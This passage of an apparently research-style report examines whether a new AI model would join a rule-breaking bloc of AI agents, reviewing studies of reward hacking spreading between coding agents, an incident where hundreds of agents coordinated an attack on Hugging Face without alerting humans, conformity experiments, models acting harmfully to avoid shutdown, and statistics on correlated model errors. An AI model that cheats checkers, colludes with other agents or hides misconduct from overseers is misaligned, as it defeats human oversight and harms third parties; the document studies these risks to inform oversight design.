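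All of these live teams and networks ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and the other models only saw prepared records. The network results therefore describe how cheating spreads among copies of one model, not how a newly trained model would act in a group of different models.

### Whether a different origin protects a model

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of different models. They trained two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B, on programming tasks with a checker that could be fooled, until both often fooled it. They then gave 14 other models code from these two that had passed the checker, presented as examples from a teammate, and set them different tasks. A stricter checker confirmed which new submissions were cheats. The table shows the cheating rates for eight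 of the 14 models when they had ten examples.

| Model given the examples | Developer | Cheated after Qwen's examples | Cheated after Gemma's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | 76.7% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 3.8% | 0.0% |
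| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, without the cheating | Alibaba | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The models most likely to copy the Qwen cheater came from Anthropic and Google, so belonging to a different model family did not prevent copying. An honest model with the same base as the cheater almost never copied it.

That honest model may have failed to copy the cheat because it did not understand it. When the Qwen cheater instead wrote plans in ordinary language for others to carry out, the honest model cheated on up to 9 per cent of problems. A larger relative, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, copied nothing from code but cheated on up to 37 per cent of problems when following the plans. Weak models may therefore look safer in such tests than they are.

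GPT-5.5 is capable, so inability is a less likely explanation for its low cheating rate. But when Hu and colleagues let models revise code that had failed the checker, GPT-5.5 cheated in roughly 15 to 25 per cent of those cases when given examples from the Qwen cheater. An assessor who looked only at its first attempts would have missed this.

The developer is also a poor guide to whether a model will cheat. With ten examples from the Qwen cheater, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated more often than any other model, while Claude Opus 5.5 copied nothing in Vaid's study. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 copied almost nothing in the study with the Qwen cheater, while several other OpenAI models usually cheated in Vaid's experiments. However, the two studies also used different tasks, and no honest solution could pass Vaid's faulty tests.

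Hu and colleagues worked out when a few cheats would multiply as agents learn from one another's code. Suppose that a small share x of the passing code in circulation cheats, and each agent sees k pieces of it chosen at random. The chance that exactly one of them is a cheat is about kx. Let θ be the probability that an agent with one cheat in view produces a cheat, and u the probability that an agent with none in view passes. The share of cheats in the next round is then about Rx, where

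R = kθ / u

Cheating dies out if R is below 1 and grows if R is above 1. In an illustrative case with k = 5 and θ = 0.1, R is about 0.6 if honest agents pass 80 per cent of the time. If they pass 25 per cent of the time, R is 2 and the share of cheats doubles each round while it remains small. On hard tasks, the rate of cheating rose in a chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents after the original cheater had left, and their code contained increasingly persuasive justifications for the cheat. A skilled and honest sixth model would help to dilute a bloc's cheating only on tasks where honest work can succeed.

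The cheater could also take work from honest models. When Hu and colleagues had coordinating models assign tasks based on past results, several chose the cheater more often than an honest version of it. An honest new model could face the same disadvantage when competing for work against incumbents with falsified results.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a security test, intending each to work alone. About 1,200 found one another on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and roughly 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research investigated what the agents had done and why. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra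 and Greenblatt, 2026), found that over 90 per cent of 533 agents active on the board soon joined the attack.

Those 533 agents had all been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, so they were not really newcomers. Many had impossible tasks and were already looking for ways to cheat, so the figure doesn't show what a typical agent would do when it met such a group. However, agents that found the board during the attack also joined quickly.

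The investigators used an AI model to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and did not have time to check its work in detail. An agent could have several reasons. The model classified 97 as wanting information about the program that would score them, or access to it, and 89 as hoping to find a solution to their task or records of earlier attempts. Another agent had assigned the work to 25 of them. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group.

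The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that its task was impossible and added, "peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the activity malicious and refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human or reporting the behaviour outside the group, but found none that did. Some of them thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. Agents sometimes raised their concerns on the message board instead, treating the group as the authority.

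This is the closest thing to a real case of AIs joining a harmful group, but it is weak evidence of how a new model from another developer would behave. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on one internal OpenAI model and the rest on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They had similar tasks and expected the same kind of scoring. One OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain situations. The same choice made by hundreds of near-copies for similar reasons is much weaker evidence than if hundreds of independent models had made it.

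### Four reasons to join in

The agents might have joined because they shared the group's values, because others were doing it, because the same reward tempted them all, or because the group had information they needed. A new model with different values or a different task might join under some of these explanations but not others.

| Explanation | Entrant with other values but the same task | Entrant with the same values but another task |
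|---|---|---|
| Shared values | Stays out | Joins |
| Conformity | Joins if the group's example is strong enough | Joins |
| Shared incentives | Joins if it wants the same reward | Stays out unless rule-breaking also pays in its own job |
| Useful information | Joins if honest methods have failed | Stays out unless the information helps with its own task |

The explanation that newcomers respond to the same incentives as the group has strong support. Vaid told some agents working alone that the system accepted code if it passed the visible tests. These agents had no teammate to copy, yet 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such message. The message made the reward for cheating clearer, but Vaid also interprets it as a kind of permission.

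In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested twelve models from many developers. Each model acted as a company's purchasing assistant, under a regulation that favoured certified suppliers charging nearly twice as much as the others. With a small fine and little chance of an audit, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified supplier 8 per cent of the time. With the added news that a peer had been fined, its rate rose to 92 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 12 to 80 per cent.

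When the models learned that a peer had been fined, they responded to the consequence rather than copying the peer. Copying would have lowered their compliance, since a fined peer had presumably broken the rule. News that a peer had escaped an audit had a smaller effect and significantly reduced compliance in only two models. Okamoto and colleagues point out that such news can also change what an agent regards as normal, so the experiment does not completely isolate the effect of incentives.

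Advertising weak penalties may make a new model more likely to join a bloc. Gemini 3 Flash always complied when the regulation was a plain command, but only 34 per cent of the time when the same command came with a small, unlikely fine, which it apparently treated as an acceptable cost.

Information that helps with a task can also lead agents to cheat. When Vaid showed lone agents a working cheat without saying who had written it, the number that cheated rose from 4 to 12 of 60. Agents also cheated in 14 per cent of cases after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none when the record was empty. The failures gave them nothing to copy but suggested that honest work would not pass. In the Hugging Face incident, the most common reasons for joining also concerned information that agents thought would help them pass.

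Conformity probably adds to these effects. Agents copied a cheat in 84 of 84 cases when it appeared as a teammate's work, and in 72 of 84 when the same code appeared as their own earlier attempt. But a chat message from the cheater recommending the cheat made no difference. Agents usually copied the cheat after seeing one accepted example, so they did not need to see a majority cheating.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) placed a rule-breaking peer in teams of agents and drew the models at random from several developers. Agents that justified cheating often described it as their own group's rule, with phrases such as "the team norm". The peer influenced models that were still deciding when it spoke, whereas GPT agents submitted their work without reading its message. The study found no clear evidence that the other agents influenced one another, but it could easily have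 missed such an effect because they posted messages in only 9 of the 140 teams with a rule-breaking peer.

Agents can also conform to fit in, even when the group has no useful information. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes a test in which models voted at a simulated meeting on a question with no correct answer. Five of the six models followed their colleagues more when the ballot was named instead of secret, or when the vote would count in a performance review. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) notes that much earlier research used questions with correct answers, where an agent might follow others because it thinks they know better.

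Whether a new model's own values could withstand a group depends on how strong both are. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured this for opinions, using nine models and 100 pairs of opposing views. They found that one formula fitted most cases well:

P = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

P is the probability that an agent chooses the first view. The balance of opinion in the group, m, runs from −1 if everyone holds the second view to 1 if everyone holds the first. h is the agent's own leaning towards the first view, and β is how strongly the agent responds to m and h. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

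Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first view is "report the misconduct" and that a new model has β = 2 and h = 0.3. It would report 77 per cent of the time in an evenly divided group, but only 6 per cent of the time if everyone else favoured silence. A model with the same β and h = 1.2 would still report 69 per cent of the time in that silent group. A new model may therefore go along with a group whose values are worse than its own, unless it holds its values strongly.

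In the experiments, groups of Gemma 3 27B agents always came to favour renewable energy over fossil fuels, even when nearly all the agents started out favouring fossil fuels. For more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs, however, the formula predicted that such a group could remain stuck with the view its members would have rejected if they had started evenly split. Each group contained copies of one model, and agents risk nothing by stating an opinion, so the numbers don't apply directly to a bloc of different models that breaks rules.

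The evidence for shared values is weaker. Hu and colleagues showed that a model can copy a cheater without sharing its origin, but the two could still have similar values. Perrault and Wilder argue that it is hard to tell from public evidence about the Hugging Face incident whether agents cared about the group's success or helped it for some other reason.

In their own experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the incident, valued another model's credits as much as its own if that model was its continuation or had similar goals, and less in most other cases. It was more generous when future partners could see its choices. Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly every model, whether or not it could expect anything in return. If these tendencies carried over to blocs, a new model like Sol would be more likely to join one whose goals it shared, while one like Fable might help members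 with quite different goals. Neither result shows that the model would break a rule to join or help a bloc.

On current evidence, a new model is most likely to copy a rule-breaking group when it has the same kind of task as the group, honest methods have failed, and cheating earns the reward. Training it separately does not remove that risk. A model whose job is to audit the group has less to gain from copying it, but the group's apparent success may still affect its judgement. Hu and colleagues had models accept or reject other agents' code. The models blocked most cheats, but most models let more through when they could see that the code had passed the ordinary checker.

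### Testing an entrant among rule-breakers

To find out which explanation fits the sixth model, an assessor could place it in a group of agents that falsify invoices and vary one condition at a time:

- Show it the method without saying who used it. If it cheats as often as when it sees the group use the method, information or incentives explain the result better than conformity.
- Show that the group approves of cheating, but not how to do it. If cheating still rises, the method alone cannot be the reason.
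- Give it a job in which cheating earns it nothing. If it still joins, the reward is not the main reason.
- Replace the group's models with models from another developer, without changing their names or actions. Any difference must come from something in how they write or behave.

The test should give the newcomer a working way to report the group to a person, because some agents in the Hugging Face incident apparently saw no way to do so. It should also let the newcomer try again after an honest attempt fails, because GPT-5.5 cheated much more often on such retries.

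Warnings can help if they arrive before the record marks a cheat as accepted. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one unlabelled cheat among six teammates' work. That fell to 12 when one honest agent warned them in the team chat, and to 2 when two did. But when the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent still cheated after a warning. Vaid recommends that systems run hidden tests before accepting any work, and suggests studying whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared record would stop them from spreading. For the invoice agents, a hidden test would mean checking each invoice against records they cannot see or change before any other agent learns that it has passed.

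## Measuring how far models move together, and what one more model adds

Testing the sixth model on its own shows how often it would join a bloc, but not whether it would join in the same situations as the other five. The correlation of dispositions (r below) measures how much more likely one model is to join given that another would. Nobody has measured it for joining a bloc. Researchers have mostly measured how much models' mistakes overlap, because a wrong answer is much easier to identify than a model siding with another AI.

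### Agreement beyond chance

Two good models often agree simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) that corrects for this. If c is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy, then

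CAPA = (c − e) / (1 − e)

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and a negative score means they agree less. The maximum is 1.

Two unrelated models agree on a four-option question if both are right, or if both are wrong and pick the same one of the three wrong options. If each is right 90 per cent of the time, their expected agreement, e, is 0.9 × 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.1)/3, or 81.3 per cent. The invented pairs below all agree on 85 per cent of questions, but their scores differ greatly.

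| Accuracy of each model | Observed agreement | Agreement expected by chance | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 81.3% | 0.20 |
| 70% | 85% | 52.0% | 0.69 |
| 50% | 85% | 33.3% | 0.78 |

CAPA can also use the probability a model gives each option, not just its first choice. If one model gives A 51 per cent and B 49 per cent, and another gives the reverse, their answers differ but their probabilities are almost the same.

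Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among post-trained models.

The team also used nine models as judges, and all nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the team adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. An auditing model could therefore approve an incumbent's bad work without favouring the incumbent, because the auditor would have made the same error.

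### How often different models make the same mistake

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) describe algorithmic monoculture as the tendency of models that share components, such as training data, to fail on the same inputs. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for it on two public leaderboards. On the first, which covered 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

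Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but accurate models made similar mistakes even when they had different developers and designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. Such a result is a good reason to recheck a model's lineage record.

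More recent studies also find strong correlations between models from different developers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models pick the better of two answers. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56, although each model was right more than 90 per cent of the time. Across the six leading models tested, pairs from different companies had about the same correlation (0.42) as pairs of Google models (0.40). *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) likewise found that pairs of small models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than other pairs when estimating unfamiliar quantities.

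Forecasts appear to be even more closely correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events with known outcomes. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of this correlation arises because Spiro defined error as the forecast minus the outcome. The outcome is the same for all three models, so even random guesses would have correlated errors. The comparison with people is also rough, because the human range comes from other research.

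### Choosing a baseline

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object more generally that any claim of excess agreement depends on how much agreement the analyst expects from independent models. Suppose two unrelated models each answer 90 per cent of easy yes-or-no questions correctly and 50 per cent of hard ones. If half the questions are easy and half are hard, the models will be both right or both wrong on 66 per cent of them. An analyst who knows only that each model is 70 per cent accurate would expect 58 per cent and wrongly conclude that the models have something in common.

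When Jo and colleagues added question difficulty to the baseline, much of the correlation that earlier studies had found disappeared, and some became slightly negative. But they had to infer difficulty from the models' own results, so if every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects look hard and the baseline attributes the shared errors to difficulty. OpenAI's models seemed correlated only when the team analysed them together with models from other developers.

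When they reanalyzed the smaller of the two leaderboards, they could not tell whether the models were independent or too alike for the test to work. On the larger one, the models formed two clusters that seemed to reflect who made them rather than what they were good at, so some real monoculture remained.

Difficulty can also be measured without the models under test. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured it by disagreement among 100 human annotators. Nine models voting together were much less accurate than nine independent voters would have been, and difficulty measured this way explained at most about a third of that shortfall. Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty with a separate set of weaker models, and the correlation among the leading models barely changed. Difficulty therefore explains some of the similarity, but probably not most of it among leading models.

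In a test of whether models would join a bloc, temptation is the equivalent of difficulty. Five models might all join because the reward is large, even if their training has nothing in common. An assessor who wants to predict whether all five would join in that situation should leave the effect of this shared temptation in r. An assessor who wants to know whether a model with a different lineage would behave differently should remove it, because changing the lineage would not reduce the reward.

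### From mistakes to dispositions

Correlated mistakes are only indirect evidence of correlated dispositions. A mistake usually reflects missing or wrong information, whereas a model might join a bloc even with accurate information. Two models could get the same court case wrong because they were trained on the same web page, and still differ in whether they would report a fraud.

Models that make similar mistakes still differ greatly in conduct. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models in 35 workplace scenarios where the model could act harmfully to avoid a threat, such as being shut down. Misconduct rates varied by 62 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never misbehaved, and two Gemini models misbehaved most.

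Such differences limit how high r can be. If one model misbehaves in 60 per cent of cases and another in 5 per cent, their correlation cannot exceed about 0.19, even if the first misbehaves in every case where the second does. A low r is therefore little reassurance that the first model will behave well when the second does not.

The type of misconduct may also follow lineage more closely than mistakes do. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) found that model families differed in whether they broke rules openly or indirectly. But *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) found that six of eight models, from several developers, sometimes tried to attack a party outside their assigned task. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends treating serious misalignment in one developer's model as evidence about other developers' models, since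 its likely causes are not specific to one company's methods.

Similarity in ordinary work could also understate how closely models would act together when they had a reason to. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which models and people named things such as a city or a letter. When the researchers rewarded matching answers, two copies of a model matched 72 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for two people. When they rewarded different answers, copies still matched 27 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for people. The pattern was weaker but still present between different models. Members of a bloc would gain by acting alike, so an r estimated from tests that don't reward matching may be too low.

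### How many independent models there are

A standard formula from survey statistics converts a correlation into an effective number of independent models. For n models with an average correlation of r between pairs, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five models with r = 0.5 are worth 5/3, or about 1.7, independent models. As n grows, this number approaches 1/r, so no number of models with r = 0.5 is worth more than two independent ones.

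*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) describes a real case similar to this example, in which five models classified software. The table compares its results with those of Kohli and of Hossain and colleagues.

| Group | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Five models classifying software | 0.52 | 1.6 |
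| Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Six leading models and five small open-weight ones | 0.19 | 3.8 |

In Kohli's study, the first five models were equivalent to 1.96 independent ones, and the other four added only 0.22. Hossain and colleagues gained much more by adding small, weaker models, whose errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. But by majority vote, the group of 11 was right slightly less often than GPT, Claude and Grok alone, because the small models made more mistakes. If dispositions behave like errors, a weak model could add more independence than another leading one, provided it is capable enough to detect what the bloc is doing.

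The effective number describes how much independent information a group of models provides. It does not give the chance that every model would join a bloc. Estimating that chance requires assumptions about how the models come to act alike.

### If one cause decides for several models

The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. Several new models appear after a bloc has formed, and each has an 80 per cent chance of joining it. With probability r, a single draw decides for all of them, as if they had inherited one disposition from one source. Otherwise each decides alone. In this set-up, r is also the ordinary correlation between any two models' choices. The chance that all n join is

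0.8r + (1 − r) × 0.8ⁿ

and the chance that at least one stays out is whatever remains.

| r | At least one of five stays out | At least one of ten stays out | None of five joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 89% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 55% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 25% | 27% | 18% |

If the models are independent, doubling their number makes it much more likely that at least one stays outside the bloc. At a correlation of r = 0.9, doubling adds only about two percentage points to that chance, and no number of further models could raise it above 28 per cent. But high correlation also makes it far more likely that no model joins the bloc, because the models behave almost like a single draw and may all stay out together.

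Reducing each model's chance of joining may achieve more than making the models less alike. With five models, r = 0.5 and an 80 per cent chance that each joins, the chance that at least one stays out is 44 per cent. Cutting r to 0.3 raises that to 53 per cent, while cutting each model's chance of joining to 60 per cent raises it to 66. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found something similar for mistakes. With one way of reading models' internal activity, pairing models from different families cut the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another, that share rose slightly.

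In the opening example, the five incumbents have already joined, and the question is whether the sixth model will. Under the same assumptions, the sixth stays out 20 per cent of the time at r = 0, 6 per cent at r = 0.5 and less than 1 per cent at r = 0.9. The incumbents' behaviour is evidence that a common cause favoured the bloc, and this evidence is strongest when joining seemed unlikely beforehand. If each model had only a one-in-ten chance of joining, as in the opening example, and r were just 0.1, the sixth would stay out less than once in a thousand times, because five models would almost never all join independently.

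That result depends heavily on the all-or-nothing draw. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses a less extreme description of correlated errors, in which each model's tendency combines a part shared by all models with a part of its own. If joining a bloc worked the same way, a strong shared part would make every model more likely to join without guaranteeing that any would. Each new model would then add to the chance that at least one stays outside the bloc, but by less than the model before it.

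Real failures seem to fall between the two descriptions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on the same 330 mathematics problems. All the models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent, while a shared-factor calculation predicted 2.1 per cent. The count is small, but it suggests that something occasionally makes all the models fail at once.

Chen also proved that correlations between pairs cannot determine how often a whole group fails together. For example, suppose three entrants each join half the time and no pair is correlated. All three join 12.5 per cent of the time if they decide independently, 25 per cent if the number joining is always odd, and never if it is always even. An assessor should therefore test all the models on the same cases and count how often they all join.

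Entrants can also move together because each one's best choice depends on what the others do. Suppose a selfish entrant gets a tenth of the bloc's gains if it joins and 10 if it stays out. If the bloc gains 65 with one entrant and 120 with two, an entrant that joins alone gets 6.5 and would do better outside, but if both join, each gets 12. Two entrants with unrelated training would then both join if each expected the other to, and Ballestero and colleagues' results suggest that models are good at settling on the same choice.

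### When one outsider is enough

A single outsider can stop a bloc if it sees the misconduct, reports it to someone the bloc does not control, and provides evidence that person can check. A model that audits invoices might do all three. The bloc can ignore an outsider that only translates documents, or one whose work it can quietly send to a member instead.

A model that stays out of the bloc may also not report what it sees. If only half the outsiders in the example report, the chance that at least one of five independent entrants reports falls from 67 to 41 per cent. At r = 0.9, the chance is about 22 per cent.

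The rule for acting on reports can reverse the effect of correlation. Suppose the five entrants are auditors and every outsider reports. If one report is enough to start an investigation, independence helps, because the chance of an investigation is 67 per cent at r = 0 and 25 per cent at r = 0.9. If an investigation requires reports from at least three of the five, the chance is 6 per cent at r = 0 and 19 per cent at r = 0.9. When models are this likely to join, requiring a majority therefore loses most of the benefit of their independence.

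People who act on one report must investigate false alarms too, and they have to know which model to believe. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and at least one was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. A majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. In Chen's study, four methods of choosing which model to trust on each question achieved almost none of the possible improvement. An auditor has an advantage over a lone expert on law if it can point to a particular invoice and the payment that contradicts it, because a person can then check the claim without trusting the auditor.

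People who have good reason to think joining is unlikely might prefer similar models. If each of five models has a 10 per cent chance of joining, raising r from 0 to 0.9 increases the chance that none joins from 59 to 87 per cent. But it also increases the chance that all five join from 0.001 to 9 per cent. Similar models are better if even one member could do serious damage, while varied models are better if the bloc is dangerous only when no model is left to report it.

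### Estimating r for a particular model

A lineage record gives a starting point for estimating r. If the sixth model began from an incumbent's weights or was trained on its answers, r is probably higher than for a model with neither link. But no published method converts lineage into a value of r, and a separate lineage does not justify setting r to zero, because models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

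If the record has gaps, an assessor can compare the models' writing. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compressed pairs of answers from 38 models, since two answers with a similar structure take up less space when compressed together. They removed the effects of length and of how often each character appeared. Pairs of models that were less alike by this measure gave the same wrong answers less often on all ten sets of questions, but the relationship was modest, averaging −0.22.

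Similarities in writing can also be superficial. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied code that people submitted to programming contests as AI assistants spread. The wording of the code became more alike, but Burtch found no evidence that the contestants' approaches did.

Models with nearly identical value profiles can still choose differently in the same case, so value surveys deserve less weight than their high correlations suggest. Setting r to a profile correlation of 0.99 would make the models look almost like copies.

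Side-taking tests provide the most direct evidence, if the assessor gives every model the same scenarios. Suppose that in 200 scenarios the sixth model sides with the other AIs 40 per cent of the time, an incumbent does so 50 per cent of the time, and both do so in 30 per cent of scenarios. Unrelated models would coincide in 20 per cent. Dividing the excess by the largest spread that such rates allow gives

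r = (0.30 − 0.40 × 0.50) / √(0.40 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.50) ≈ 0.41

The estimate becomes unreliable when siding with other AIs is rare. If each model does so in only 2 of the 200 scenarios, one shared scenario raises r from about zero to 0.5. Models may also all behave well because they recognise a test, which hides how they would differ in real work.

A developer can learn more by repeating the sixth model's post-training with the same data but different random choices. Cohen and colleagues distinguish failures caused by the data from failures caused by chance in training. If only some versions join the bloc, another training run could produce one that stays out, but if they all join, the developer probably needs different data.

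The biggest assumption is that models would move together in a real bloc as they do in tests. No lasting bloc exists to check this against, and members of a real one might coordinate in ways the tests did not allow. An assessor should therefore use a range of values for r. In the example where each model has an 80 per cent chance of joining and the five incumbents have joined, the sixth model has a 10 per cent chance of staying out if r is 0.3, and a 2 per cent chance if r is 0.8. Even 10 per cent is too low for people to rely on the sixth model as their only check.
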